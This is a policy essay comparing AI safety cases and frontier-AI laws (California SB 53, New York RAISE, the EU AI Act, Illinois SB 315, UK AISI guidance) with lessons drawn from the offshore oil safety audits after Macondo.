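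Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases where nobody can specify adequate safeguards in advance, as with future models whose dangers are poorly understood. The developer can then choose the methods that suit its system. A safety case also needs a skilled reviewer, preferably from outside the company, to find weak points in its argument. Where good practice is already clear, as with keeping records, a safety case would only add paperwork.

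Their illustrative safety case relies heavily on argument. Its objective is a chance of less than 1 in 10 million a year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the arithmetic for clean test records, demonstrating this directly would take about 30 million years without such an event. They argue instead that the model is not capable enough to cause one, and support this with capability tests. The case leaves a margin for a year of improvements in the software around the model and for some extra training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

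It is getting harder to claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, at least in hacking. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level, so a safety case for that model would have to rest on its safeguards. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and Taylor and colleagues' findings suggest this is still true.

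Reviewing safety cases would take a lot of expert work. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submitted one for every new version in the GPT, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash series, a regulator would receive about 15 a year at the recent pace of releases. Critics of safety cases in other industries say they can give false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

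### The first offshore safety-management audits

The first cycle of offshore safety-management audits after Macondo is the oil industry's best example of how flexible rules can go wrong. It made sense to let companies adapt their safety programmes to their own operations, because a small producer in shallow water has different risks from BP in deep water. But companies could also choose how to audit those programmes, and their reports differed so much that BSEE, the offshore regulator, could not judge whether many of the programmes worked.

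Suppose one operator's auditor checked 200 maintenance records and found ten overdue inspections, while another operator's auditor interviewed three managers and found no problems. The first operator would look worse on paper but might well be safer. The flexible rule had produced many audits but little usable information. BSEE needed two more cycles to learn that half of the problems were in putting written programmes into practice, though it could have asked about this from the start.

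The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, which closes their study of safety rules for high-hazard industries, says that rules requiring a management system may not work if the regulator can't check compliance or companies can't meet their obligations. It also found that claims for and against each type of regulation too often rest on anecdotes. The offshore audits are one more case and don't amount to proof.

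Still, the case suggests that AI regulators could let companies choose how they control a risk while setting how outsiders judge those controls. An AI standard could leave the design of a monitoring system open but require every auditor to report how many alarms the system raised, how many of them staff reviewed within a day, and what the auditor found when following a sample of alarms from start to finish. This wouldn't require agreement on how to monitor an AI agent.

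AI audits also go out of date faster than offshore ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its software or its users change. They propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They also propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much an auditor relied on the company's own statements. The lowest level matches the best current practice. The top two, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

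### What current laws and codes demand

Most current AI laws leave the main choices to the developer. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Its voluntary code of practice explains how to comply but lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

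*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that California, New York and the EU code all require developers to plan for the risks of using models inside the company. Companies often use a new model for weeks or months before releasing it. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A law that covered only released models would not have applied to it during that time.

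Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The UK has no comparable law. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent. It argues that progress in AI has outpaced several current ways of managing risk, especially as risks now appear while companies are still developing a model. AISI hopes to develop best practice with the industry rather than impose requirements, and that work could later inform formal standards.

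| Duty | Where | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California; New York from 2027 | Management-based |
| Plan for the risks of internal use | California, New York and the EU code | Management-based |
| Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | EU AI Act | Mostly management-based, with some features of a general duty |
| Report serious incidents | California, New York, Illinois and the EU | Prescriptive |
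| Protect whistleblowers | California | Prescriptive |
| Have an independent audit every year | Illinois from 2028 | Prescriptive about the audit, management-based in what it examines |
| Adopt AISI's recommended practices | UK | None, because they are voluntary |

None of these duties is a performance standard with a measurable limit set by the government, which is reasonable while measurements of risk vary so widely. The prescriptive duties mostly concern information, where good practice is clearest. But the same laws leave open other procedures that a committee could already specify, such as what records to keep and what a test report must contain.

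Making a company follow its own framework also penalises precision, unless a regulator or standards body sets a minimum for what every framework must contain. A developer that promises two-person approval for every copy of its weights breaks the law if it forgets once, but it would be much harder to catch if it had promised only "appropriate controls". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that the way California implements SB 53 will influence AI governance elsewhere, so if California accepts vague frameworks, other jurisdictions could too.

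The delay until 2028 gives Illinois time to settle a common scope and format before the first audits. BSEE did not do this before its audits began. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a test. But at OpenAI's recent pace, about six new versions would come out between audits, so auditors would need to examine how the company checks each version rather than rely on the one they happened to see.

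*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI. The missing measures include legal powers to examine models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous activity. American offshore regulators have had most of these for decades. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible model releases, a problem that oil regulators do not have.

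*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law from the advocacy group ARI, would have rules tighten automatically. A regulator would set standards based partly on industry practice and could never let them fall below a level already reached. The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on lowering standards would work well for record-keeping, since a requirement to keep transcripts for two years could never be cut to one. It would work badly for test scores, because whenever someone rebuilt a worn-out test such as ExploitBench, the regulator would first have to decide which score on the new test was equal to the old one.
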